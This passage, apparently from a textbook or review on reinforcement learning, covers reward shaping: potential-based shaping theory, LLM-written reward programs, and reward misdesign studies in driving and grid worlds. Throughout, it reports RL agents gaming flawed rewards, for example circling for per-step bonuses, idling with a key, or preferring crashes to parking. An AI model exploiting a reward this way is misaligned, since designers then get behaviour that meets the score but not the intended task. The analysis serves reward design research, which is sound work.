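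Shaping therefore saved a great deal of training, and Berner and colleagues consider it important to their success. But the tests do not show that OpenAI Five needed shaping to learn, since nobody ran the win-only version at full scale. Like the chess program that plays against a copy of itself, the win-only agents had some wins to learn from at every stage. The robot arm, by contrast, never stacked the bricks by accident, so its success-only reward stayed at zero.

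OpenAI Five fell into local optima despite its shaped reward. At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in one of the three lanes that connect the bases and fight whoever came. Berner and colleagues call this a "large local minimum", because staying together earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. They then assigned heroes to lanes at random during training and penalised them for leaving, although a later test suggested this may have been unnecessary.

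The agents also learned to avoid Roshan, a powerful monster whose defeat brings a large reward, because every early attempt to fight it failed. They still avoided it once their heroes were strong enough to win. OpenAI randomized Roshan's health in each training game so that even weak heroes could sometimes kill it.

The shaped reward did not measure winning exactly. A team member discovered by accident that agents with 128 of the network's learned parameters set to zero won about 55% of games against the unchanged version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not found the improvement.

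OpenAI Five could succeed despite flaws in its reward partly because it trained so much, for about 45,000 years of play over ten months by OpenAI's estimate. An early version beat amateur teams even though a bug gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25. Few robotics projects could make up for an imperfect reward with that much practice.

### When a language model writes the reward

Designers can now ask a language model which states are useful. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a task description and had it write the reward as a short program. They then trained agents on that reward with PPO. Nine of their 13 tasks took place in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds where an agent may have to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The other four involved simulated arms and running or hopping bodies. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language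 model from 2025, for most of the work.

The model's first attempts failed in two main ways. In the first, which Wang and colleagues call *reward flooding*, small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing. In the DoorKey-8×8 task, one program gave the agent 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. In the second, the model made errors about the environment, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. Less often, a reward was too small to have any effect.

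Wang and colleagues repaired the rewards in a loop. An agent first trains on the new reward for 500 episodes. If it succeeds in fewer than 20% of episodes but its average reward is above 0.5, an automatic check warns that it may be collecting rewards without finishing the task. If its success rate is below 10% and its average reward is below 0.1, the check warns that the reward may be too weak. The language model then receives its old program, the results, any warnings and a list of common mistakes, and writes a new version. After up to three rounds, a new agent trains on the final reward for 3,000 episodes.

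One repair fixed a reward program with a flaw much like the earlier example of an agent that stands still with a key. The model's first program for DoorKey-8×8 gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step the agent held the key before opening the door. Waiting for 25 steps therefore earned as much as opening the door, and opening it ended the per-step reward. In the trial run, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. The final version gave no reward for holding the key and penalised the agent for making no progress for 60 steps. After full training, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

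The average success rates over ten runs show how much the results depended on the task:

| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After the loop | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
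| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The large gains came in tasks with keys and doors, where the stages are easy to name. In LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent mainly has to find a way through, agents did best with no shaping, and even human-written rewards did not help.

More training does not explain the gains. Agents trained without shaping for as many episodes as the whole loop used still reached only 4.7% success in DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% in KeyCorridor. It is less clear which part of the loop produced the gains. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the results and asked for a better reward, success fell to 68.6% in DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. When they restored the list of common mistakes but left out the automatic warnings, success rose to 87.6% and 70.7%. The list, which includes an instruction not to add rewards for every step, seems to account for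 much of the improvement.

In a stricter test on two tasks, Wang and colleagues gave three language models the list and a full description of the environment before their first attempt. The loop raised the average in five of the six cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. In KeyCorridor, the informed first attempts averaged 52.1% with Haiku and 84.2% with the larger Claude Opus 5. Giving the model this information at the start, or using a better model, may therefore make much of the later repair unnecessary.

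The automatic check can also make the reward worse. The running and hopping tasks have no definition of success, so the check detected high rewards with a success rate of zero and reported a problem every time. The language model then removed useful parts of the reward. For the hopping body, the loop ended with a return of 525, while the environment's ordinary reward produced 882 with the same amount of training. Wang and colleagues replaced the faulty check with one that follows the trend in the return. This stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the results.

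### What separates the successes from the failures

Rewarding each stage only once would have prevented the circling in DoorKey-8×8, but it is not essential. A repeated reward for a stage is safe only if finishing the task earns more than waiting at that stage for the rest of the episode. The brick-stacking arm received its rewards on every step and still learned to finish, because the episode continued after the bricks were stacked and the arm kept being rewarded for the finished task. Suppose the arm lifts the brick at step 50. From then until step 150, holding the brick earns 25, while stacking it at step 75 earns about 81. If stacking had instead ended the episode with a single reward of 1, it would have earned only about 7, and holding the brick would have been the best policy.

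The order of the stages matters less than the guidance between them. The reward that taught the arm to reach and lift had its stages in the right order and was largest for the last one, but it gave the arm no guidance between lifting and stacking, and that gap caused trouble. Dota 2 has no single sequence of stages. Heroes earn rewards for gold, towers and survival in whatever order the game allows, and a team that does these things well usually gets closer to winning.

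Several of the successful projects also let agents practise a late stage before they had mastered the earlier ones. OpenAI did this by weakening Roshan, and Andrychowicz and colleagues did it by starting half of the training episodes for picking up the box with the box already in the gripper. They later found that putting some of the targets on the table worked too. Popov and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly. When they started some episodes with the brick in the hand, some of the arms learned to complete the task even when rewarded only for lifting and stacking.

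When episodes started at points all along a successful run, the arm learned from the success-only reward in every trial. It needed a million steps, a tenth of the limit given for learning from scratch with shaping. This method avoids the staged reward and its risks, but it requires a person or an already trained policy that can perform the task, because an arm that had failed with the success-only reward could not have supplied the successful runs itself.

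It is hard to tell how much hand-tuning contributed. Popov and colleagues mention failed designs but not how many they tried, and OpenAI rarely changed its weights but added several rules to control their effects. None of the four projects varied only the amount of tuning. Wang and colleagues came closest by tuning the bonus sizes in human-written rewards. With those rewards, agents solved DoorKey-8×8 in every run but succeeded only 29% of the time in KeyCorridor, a task with similar stages.

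## Potential-based shaping: what it guarantees and what it leaves open

A designer who uses a staged reward has to check, for each new task, that finishing earns more than waiting. In 1999, Ng and colleagues described a kind of shaping term that needs no such check. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state seems. A move from state s to state s′ then earns

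F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward, where γ is the discount factor the agent learns with. Moving to a more promising state usually earns something, and moving back costs about the same.

Ng and colleagues proved that with such a term, the shaped reward and the task reward have exactly the same best policies. This holds for any potentials, even absurd ones, so a designer who applies the formula correctly can't create a wrong optimum. But the theorem only concerns which policies are best. The agent may still take a very long time to find one, or stop at a local optimum.

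### Two proofs

The shorter proof, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for single episodes, adds up the shaping terms. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the discounted terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later state except the last. The sum telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). In an endless task with bounded potentials and γ below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and can't change their order. Episodes that end need an extra condition, covered later in this section.

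Ng and colleagues' proof uses the Bellman equation, a standard equation for the value of an action. Q*(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, is the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E stands for the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

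Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The reward on the right is now the shaped reward, and Q* − Φ replaces Q* everywhere, so Q* − Φ solves the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With discounting, that equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ gives the optimal action values under shaping. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a given state, which leaves the best action unchanged.

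The same identity holds for every policy, so a policy that falls short of the best under the shaped reward falls short by the same amount under the task reward. This matters because trained agents are rarely optimal.

The identity also suggests using the true value of each state under the best policy as the potential Φ(s). The average shaped reward for an action is then its advantage, so the agent can judge the action from the next reward. A designer who knew the true values wouldn't need to train an agent, so Ng and colleagues recommend approximating them.

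### The bicycle and the key again

In Klassen's presentation of Ng and colleagues' work, the four positions of the bicycle have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move back now loses the 3 that a move forward earns, so the shaping terms cancel over a round trip. Likewise, if holding the key in the maze has a potential of 0.1, an undiscounted agent earns 0.1 for picking it up and nothing for standing still with it.

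With discounting, the shaping terms around a loop do not cancel exactly, and Bahrpeyma warns against saying that they do. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent is in a state with a potential of −9. A two-step round trip from there earns (γ² − 1) × (−9), or about 0.18, which looks like the positive loop that trapped the original bicycle agent. But the trip also delays the shaping terms, worth 9, that the agent would collect on its way to the goal. A two-step delay reduces their value by (1 − γ²) × 9, also about 0.18. The gain and loss are equal, so the agent gains nothing from the shaping term by looping, however many laps it makes.

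### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number will, in at least one task, make a policy optimal that was not optimal under the original reward. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only safe way to add rewards for a designer who knows nothing about how the task works.

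A designer who knows something about the task has more freedom. On the bicycle's row of positions, for example, a small enough bonus for moving forward is harmless, but the same bonus would fail if moving carried no penalty. Grześ notes that a shaping term is also harmless if its average is the same for every action in every state, but checking this requires knowing the probability of each possible outcome. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

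A potential rates states, so a designer can't use it to directly encode advice about actions, such as "turn left here". *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one attempt to convert arbitrary advice into potentials altered the best policy.

### A grid and four flags

Ng and colleagues tested their method on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step carried a penalty of 1. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal should make about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so a state d squares from the goal is worth roughly −d/0.8. They used this estimate as the potential, and then tried half of it. The agent learned faster with either potential than without shaping, even though the halved potential was far from the true values.

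The second test was a staged task, in which the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The designers estimated the number of steps needed to reach the goal, t. They treated the task as five equal stages and assumed that the agent was, on average, halfway through its current stage. After k stages, the potential was

Φ = −t × (5 − k − 0.5)/5

The potential starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with each flag. The state records which flags the agent has collected, so the agent earns this 0.2t only once per flag, even if it returns to the same square. Shaping again sped up learning, both with this rough estimate and with a more finely tuned one.

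Both potentials were fairly accurate. The grid had no walls, so moving closer to the goal was always progress, and the designers knew the order of the flags. These experiments therefore do not show what happens when the designer is mistaken.

### A potential is a first guess

Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for Q-learning and related methods, shaping with Φ has the same effect as adding Φ to the agent's initial Q-values and leaving the reward alone. This makes the effect of a mistake in Φ easier to predict.

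The proof compares two learners with the same experience. One receives the task reward plus the shaping term. The other receives only the task reward, but its starting estimates are higher by Φ(s) in every state. Q-learning moves its estimate for an action part of the way towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The shaping term adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's target. The second learner's higher starting estimates add γΦ(s′) to its target and Φ(s) to its current estimate. The gap between estimate and target is therefore the same for both learners, so they make the same update at this step and at every later one.

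In any state, the two learners' estimates differ by Φ(s) for every action. Almost all agents choose by comparing the estimates for their available actions, so the two learners behave identically. Potential-based shaping therefore amounts to following Sutton and Barto's advice about starting estimates. Wiewiora suggests that designers set the starting estimates and skip the shaping term when there are few enough states to list.

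A bad guess about a state's value can take many updates to correct. Suppose a designer overrates a dead end by 100 and the learning rate is 0.1, so that each update removes a tenth of the error. The error takes about 44 updates to fall to 1. The agent needs about that many updates for every action in every overrated state, and more if the estimates for neighbouring states are also wrong, because each update's target depends on them. Until then, the agent may keep choosing the dead end over the way out. If training stops too early, the agent won't learn the optimal policy, even though the shaped reward preserves it.

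Underrating a good route can be worse, because an agent that picks whatever looks best will rarely try that route and correct its estimate. Wiewiora warns that when starting values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal for the first time. If every action has a deterministic outcome, starting with values that are too high avoids this problem.

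Even perfect potentials can fail if they don't suit the agent's starting estimates of how good each action is. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true value of every state in a 25-by-25 grid as the potentials for a Q-learning agent. The shaped reward was 0 for the best action and negative for any other. When all the estimates started at 1, every action at first turned out worse than estimated, so the agent had to try them all, possibly many times. When they started at −1, a poor action could look better than untried ones, and the agent tended to repeat it. The agent failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps in both cases, but learned quickly when the estimates started at 0.

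Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to all the potentials except the final one. This keeps the designer's ranking of states and shifts the reward for every ordinary step, so a well-chosen constant can make up for unsuitable starting estimates. In a grid where only the goal carried a reward, they tried three constants with each of three starting estimates. For each estimate, only the matching constant led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

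Discounting causes another problem that no choice of constant fully removes. With γ = 0.99, moving from a state with a potential of 100 to one with a potential of 101 earns 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01, so the agent receives a small penalty for making progress. When potentials are negative, it can receive a small reward for a step in the wrong direction. These errors cancel over a whole episode, but they can mislead an agent that is still learning from single steps.

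### How the episode ends

When an episode ends, the potential of its last state can still count toward the total shaping reward, whereas in an endless task discounting shrinks that term toward zero. Without discounting, the shaping terms add up to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), so the agent earns more for ending the episode in a state with high potential.

The agent at the wall shows the effect. Suppose it starts 6 metres from the goal and its potential is minus its distance. Its total reward, including the task reward of 1 for arriving, depends on whether the designer keeps the final potential or sets it to zero:

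| How the episode ends | Final potential kept | Final potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| At the wall, 2 metres short | 4 | 6 |
| After a failed detour, 4 metres short | 2 | 6 |
| At the goal | 7 | 7 |

In the middle column, stopping at the wall beats a failed detour by 2, the same margin as under the end-of-episode distance reward that trapped the agents in Trott and colleagues' mazes. The theorem does not cover that reward because, apart from a constant for the starting position, it is what a potential-based term adds up to when the designer keeps the final potential.

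Reaching the goal still earns the most in the middle column, but in other cases, keeping the final state's potential can make the wrong ending optimal. In Grześ's example, an agent starts in a state with a potential of 0 and can reach either of two endings in one move. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent earns 100 + 10γ for the first and 1,000γ for the second, so it should choose the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

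Grześ's solution is to count the potential as zero in whatever state the episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping term for the last move, but this fails because the agent keeps whatever potential it built up before that move. (In the bicycle example the goal has a potential of 9, which does no harm because the task has only one ending.)

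When potentials are negative, the zero rule gives the last step of an episode a positive shaping reward wherever it leads. In one of Müller and Kudenko's grids, each step carried a penalty of 1, and the constant that suited the starting estimates lowered every potential by about 20. Ending an episode anywhere, even by running out of time, therefore earned about 20 extra. Some runs learned the task very quickly, but others kept returning to a state where time had once run out and never learned it within the training budget.

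### Learning from whole episodes

The two failures have the same total in the right-hand column of the table. The zero rule removes the trap at the wall, but it also removes the reward for getting close. An agent that learns only from episode totals is back to the original sparse reward, with 6 added to every total.

When the final potential is zero, the shaped return from any state s onward is the ordinary return minus Φ(s). If an agent in the ten-junction maze has never found the exit, its shaped return from the third junction is the negative of that junction's potential whether it turns left or right, so the shaping term does not help it choose.

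Basic policy gradient methods learn from these returns. Subtracting an amount that depends on the state but not on the action doesn't change their average update, because the action probabilities must add up to 1. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives this for the undiscounted case. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove that the average update is also unchanged with discounting, and that the shaping term can make individual updates noisier. A good potential may instead reduce the noise, but it won't lead the agent to the exit.

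*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses SAC (soft actor-critic) rather than PPO because methods like PPO commonly add up rewards over several steps. According to the paper, this cancels the intermediate shaping terms and leaves learning unaffected. SAC learns action values from one step at a time, much as Q-learning does.

Their description fits whole-episode returns but is too strong for PPO as people usually run it. PPO generally combines the rewards of the next several steps with a *critic*, a learned estimate of each state's value. With common settings, about two-thirds of the weight falls on the next 17 steps. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) shows that the shaping terms cancel out if the critic's estimate for each state is already lower by exactly Φ(s) than it would be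 without shaping. An untrained critic has not made this adjustment, so a step towards a higher potential still looks better than average for a while, and the potential acts as a first guess about value, as it does in Q-learning.

### Good and bad potentials in a lava field

Khabibullaev and Dandekar then measured how much the choice of potential matters. Their PPO agents had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through the single opening in a line of wall or lava, and the opening moved each episode. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no task reward. The agents saw only the seven-by-seven or five-by-five squares around them. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and another used the length of the shortest open path. They did 160 runs, ten for each condition.

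In the lava task, agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than agents with no shaping, with either size of view. The straight-line potential was no better than no shaping. The theorem covers both potentials, but only the shortest-path potential contained useful information about where the opening was.

The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. Both potentials rose from −1 at the start towards 0 at the goal, and the zero rule set the potential to 0 in lava as well. Under the straight-line potential, an agent halfway across earned about 0.5 for stepping into lava and only about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over the whole episode, the shaping terms add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent early in training responds mostly to the next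 few rewards and has not learned this yet. On a real robot, those early mistakes could be expensive even if the final policy were perfect.

The comparison bonus rewarded every move closer to the goal but did not penalize moves away from it. The agent failed to learn the task in all 20 runs with this bonus. It could earn about 2 in discounted reward by stepping back and forth between two squares, which is comparable to the return for reaching the goal, so it probably got stuck in such a loop.

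Even a good potential was not completely reliable. In the task with a wall, some agents with the smaller view and the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward that a negative potential gives for every step, even for standing still. But the loops remained when they shifted the potential so that standing still carried a small penalty, so the positive reward can't be the whole explanation.

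### Potentials learned from misleading data

The SAC experiments of Juliani and colleagues show that a bad potential can also slow a method that does respond to shaping. They wanted to learn potentials from recordings of other agents, which is convenient, but if those agents could sense something the new agent can't, the recordings make some states look better than they are for the new agent. They tested this on 18 versions of simulated tasks, mostly walking and hopping, and hid one or more sensor readings from the new agent in each.

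Potentials from two standard methods made learning worse on average. The agents' best scores averaged 0.85 and 0.96 times the score without shaping. A method that accounted for the hidden information averaged 1.29 times, although the median task improved by only 9%. The best policies were the same for all these agents, but with limited training, the quality of the potential affected how good a policy they found.

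Edmondson and Petrick (2025), in *Navigating Errors*, deliberately made the shaping term misleading. Their agents crossed a grid representing a frozen lake or rolled a ball through an open maze. At each step, the experimenters reversed the sign of the shaping term with a fixed probability (the error rate), so that it penalized good moves and rewarded bad ones. They trained each of four algorithms 15 times at each error rate.

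Q-learning took about twice as long to learn when 10% of the terms had the wrong sign, but it still learned fairly reliably up to an error rate of about 35%. PPO barely slowed until the rate passed 30%. Both broke down near 40%. DQN became unstable above 10% and SAC above 20%, perhaps because both store old experiences and learn from the same wrong rewards repeatedly.

These tolerances are encouraging for noisy advice but are weaker evidence about a designer with a fixed false belief. If 30% of the shaping terms have the wrong sign at random, the agent still receives 40% of the original term on average (0.7 − 0.3). That average is potential-based and has the right sign. If a designer overrates a dead end, the shaping term contains the same error every time the agent visits, so the errors do not average out.

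The potentials in this study also led agents along the edges of the map instead of across the middle, so that the experimenters could tell when an agent was following the potentials. In the ball maze, trained SAC agents kept to the edges even though the middle route is shorter. The longer route may have earned more reward, because the shaping term depended partly on whether the ball was moving and so was not strictly potential-based. If the theorem had applied, this would be a clear case of an agent settling on a suboptimal policy.

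### A humanoid that was easier to tune

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim et al., 2023) compared potential-based rewards with ordinary ones on a simulated humanoid learning to run. Robot designers often add rewards for an upright body, a certain height and symmetrical legs. In one condition, the agent received these rewards directly at every step. In another, it received them as potentials, so it earned reward from them only when its posture improved. A third condition omitted them. Each condition had ten training runs with PPO.

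The potential-based version learned slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher return. Its results were also more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for no shaping. The larger benefit appeared when the experimenters changed the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, and the potential-based agents handled these changes much better. With large direct rewards, agents concentrated on posture at the expense of running. A large reward for staying upright was particularly harmful because a running body naturally leans and sways.

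The designers picked the robot's target height of 0.60 metres by hand. With the direct reward, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, because that reward made the designers' guess a goal in itself. With the same target as a potential, it ran at 0.639 metres and earned more of the reward for running.

Jeon and colleagues departed from the theorem by leaving γ out of the shaping term, which they found made learning more stable. The agent still discounted its rewards by 0.99, so their term is equivalent to a proper potential-based term plus a direct reward of 0.01Φ on every step. This reward is small, but the agent collects it for as long as it stays in a high-potential state, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

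### Potentials from a language model

The theorem appeals to designers who want a language model to judge which states are useful, because they can't check every judgement. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba have a language model split the task into subgoals and score from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. They use the score, multiplied by a constant, as the potential, and argue that the best policies stay the same however wrong the scores are.

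This would be true for a single fixed subgoal in a task without an end, but the paper's algorithm changes subgoals during the episode. Suppose the agent's score rises from 0 to 1 as it completes a subgoal. The next shaping term starts from the score for the new subgoal, which may be 0, and no later term subtracts the 1. The sum therefore no longer telescopes, and the agent in effect receives a bonus for completing the subgoal. If the language model generates a pointless subgoal, this bonus may make it worthwhile for the agent to take a detour to complete it.

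Their numerical check missed this because it used a three-state task with no subgoals. To restore the guarantee, designers would have to calculate each new state's potential from the subgoal that applies from then on, and set the final potential to zero. They would also have to count completed subgoals in the potential, as Ng and colleagues did with the flags. Otherwise the agent would lose potential each time it completed one.

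Hounwanou and colleagues note that the guarantee does not cover learning speed. They write that a bad potential "can slow learning arbitrarily", for instance by directing exploration away from the useful parts of the task. They did not measure this effect because they switched the shaping term off in their training runs. Scoring every step with a 14-billion-parameter model would have taken weeks on their hardware.

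## Finding and correcting a mistaken shaping term

Potential-based shaping keeps a mistaken belief from changing which policy is best, but many designers instead write ordinary bonuses and penalties into the reward and have to find their own mistakes. They can catch some before training by adding up a few rewards by hand.

### A crash, a parked car and a completed trip

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, propose a test that needs no agent. The designer picks two sequences of events, one of which everyone would agree is better, and checks that the better one has the higher total reward. For driving, they compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. The crash should score lower than staying parked, and both should score lower than a completed trip.

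Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give an example in which a car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 for a crash. If the whole trip takes eight steps, completing it earns 8, so the best policy is still to arrive safely. But a drive with four steps of progress and then a crash earns 3, while staying parked earns 0. An agent that can't yet drive safely therefore earns more by setting off and crashing than by staying parked, and a designer who checked only the best policy would miss this.

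A crash penalty of 5 would rank these two drives correctly, because the one that crashes would total −1. It would fail on a longer trip if the car made ten steps of progress before crashing. Discounting can also undo this fix. With γ = 0.9, the four early rewards are worth 3.44 and the later penalty only 3.28, so the drive that crashes again scores higher than parking. Knox reproduces a reward function, published by Min and colleagues in 2019, in which a car can earn up to 1 per step for its speed and loses 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at top speed outweigh a crash.

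Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. Nine of the ten gave enough detail to calculate the total reward for the crash and for the parked car, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less.

The other two reward functions rank a crash last, but a policy that crashes often can still score higher than parking. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, parking earns 0 and a crash earns -50. An agent that completes nine trips in ten and crashes on the other averages 4, more than it would get by staying parked. Driving scores higher than parking as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even crash rate for the two published functions and compared it with rough estimates of how often people crash. Even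 under the stricter function, driving would score higher than parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17.

A designer might choose a low crash penalty on purpose. If the penalty is high, a beginner that crashes on most trips gets more reward by staying parked and may never get enough practice, much like the agent that stops at the wall. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but they want the designer to keep a realistic penalty in the task reward and address the danger openly, for example by starting training with a smaller penalty and raising it to the full value as the driving improves.

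Few of the papers were open about shaping. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 shaped their rewards, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the eight shaped-reward papers they examined closely, six never acknowledged the shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping term from the task reward. Only one discussed a drawback, which was that its racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track instead of taking the best line.

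The test can also start from a trained agent's behaviour. The designer takes a run that looks wrong, changes it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and compares the returns of the two versions. If the bad run earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns such comparisons into a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences, but warns that the measure can mislead if the stated preferences don't match what the person believes.

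These checks find only the mistakes that somebody thinks to look for, and they don't test what an agent will learn. The distance reward for the pixel grid would pass them easily because a pattern with fewer wrong pixels always scores higher, yet the agent trained with it learned to do nothing.

### Plotting the two returns separately

Knox recommends writing the task reward first, keeping any shaping term in a separate function, and plotting the task return and the shaped return separately during training. The shaped return can climb steadily even if the agent never finishes the task.

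| Task return | Shaped return | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The shaping term is helping, or at least not yet doing harm |
| Stays at zero or falls | Rises | The agent is collecting the added reward without finishing |
| Flat | Flat | The agent has settled into a habit, or never found anything to learn from |
| Rises | Flat or falls | The shaping term conflicts with the task or has little to do with it |

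The second pattern is a warning sign, but it can be harmless early in training, since an arm that has to stack bricks learns to lift one well before it completes a stack. If the pattern persists, the designer can compare the agent's shaped return with that of a successful run. If the agent's return is higher, the shaped reward favors the wrong behavior, and if it is lower, the agent is stuck in a local optimum.

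OpenAI Five's accidental improvement with 128 parameters set to zero resembles the last row, since it left the shaped reward about the same.

Plotting shaped return and task return separately can also reveal a programming error in potential-based shaping. If every episode starts in the same state and the final potential is zero, the difference between the two discounted returns should be the same in every episode. If it changes, the shaping term has an error.

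Only three of the eight closely examined driving papers with shaped rewards reported the return. Most compared their policies by other measures, such as how often the car crashed. Knox and colleagues point out that without the return, it is hard to know whether a car crashed because it had learned badly or because crashing was compatible with a high reward.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

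Most designers rely on trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward until the agent does well. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way. All eight groups of driving researchers who described their process to Knox and colleagues had also used trial and error.

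This process tests a reward together with one learning algorithm and its settings. To find out how much the algorithm and settings matter, Booth and colleagues used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, and the task reward is 1 for each such step. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 and then has to go back to the water. Shaped versions of the reward can also reward the agent for not being thirsty, which is useful but not the goal.

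Each reward function in the study consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 of these functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the task itself. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the ranking changed almost completely. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

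Each score was an average of only ten runs, so chance may explain part of the reshuffling, but it doesn't explain the extreme cases, which were rerun 1,000 times. With one reward function, agents spent roughly 13,000 of 400,000 training steps without hunger when γ was 0.99, and roughly 94,000 when it was 0.8.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. One of 107 handwritten functions scored 232,055 with DDQN, a refinement of DQN, but only 107 with A2C, a policy gradient method. In 30 new runs, it scored about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The gap was still large, though some shrinkage is normal when the most extreme case is retested. The best function generally differed between algorithms, but for both PPO and A2C it was the plain task reward.

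Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain task reward, but 97% of the participants shaped it. In 53% of cases, the policy that was best under the submitted reward failed the task in at least one arrangement of the food and water.

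One participant chose rewards of −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking. The participant explained that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry, which makes sense as a judgment about the agent's prospects, since it can't eat while thirsty. But the agent collects the 0.3 on every step it waits. Of the 30 participants, 83% described ranking states by how good they were and writing the ranking down as rewards, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time. This is good evidence that people who write rewards by hand confuse reward with value, as Marklund and colleagues suspected.

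Another participant's reward function worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but not when they were in opposite ones. With the longer walk, the agent got more reward by staying at the water. A designer who had tested only the short walk would have called the reward function correct.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest arrangement, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues replaced each participant's algorithm and settings with standard ones, so the participants may still have chosen well for their own agents. The result suggests that tuning a reward on one agent is a poor way to find one that will work on another. The study covers a single small task, so the size of the effect on other tasks is unknown.

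Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate for tuning a shaping term that is separate from the task reward, and for revising the task reward after an agent's behaviour reveals that the designer had misunderstood the task.
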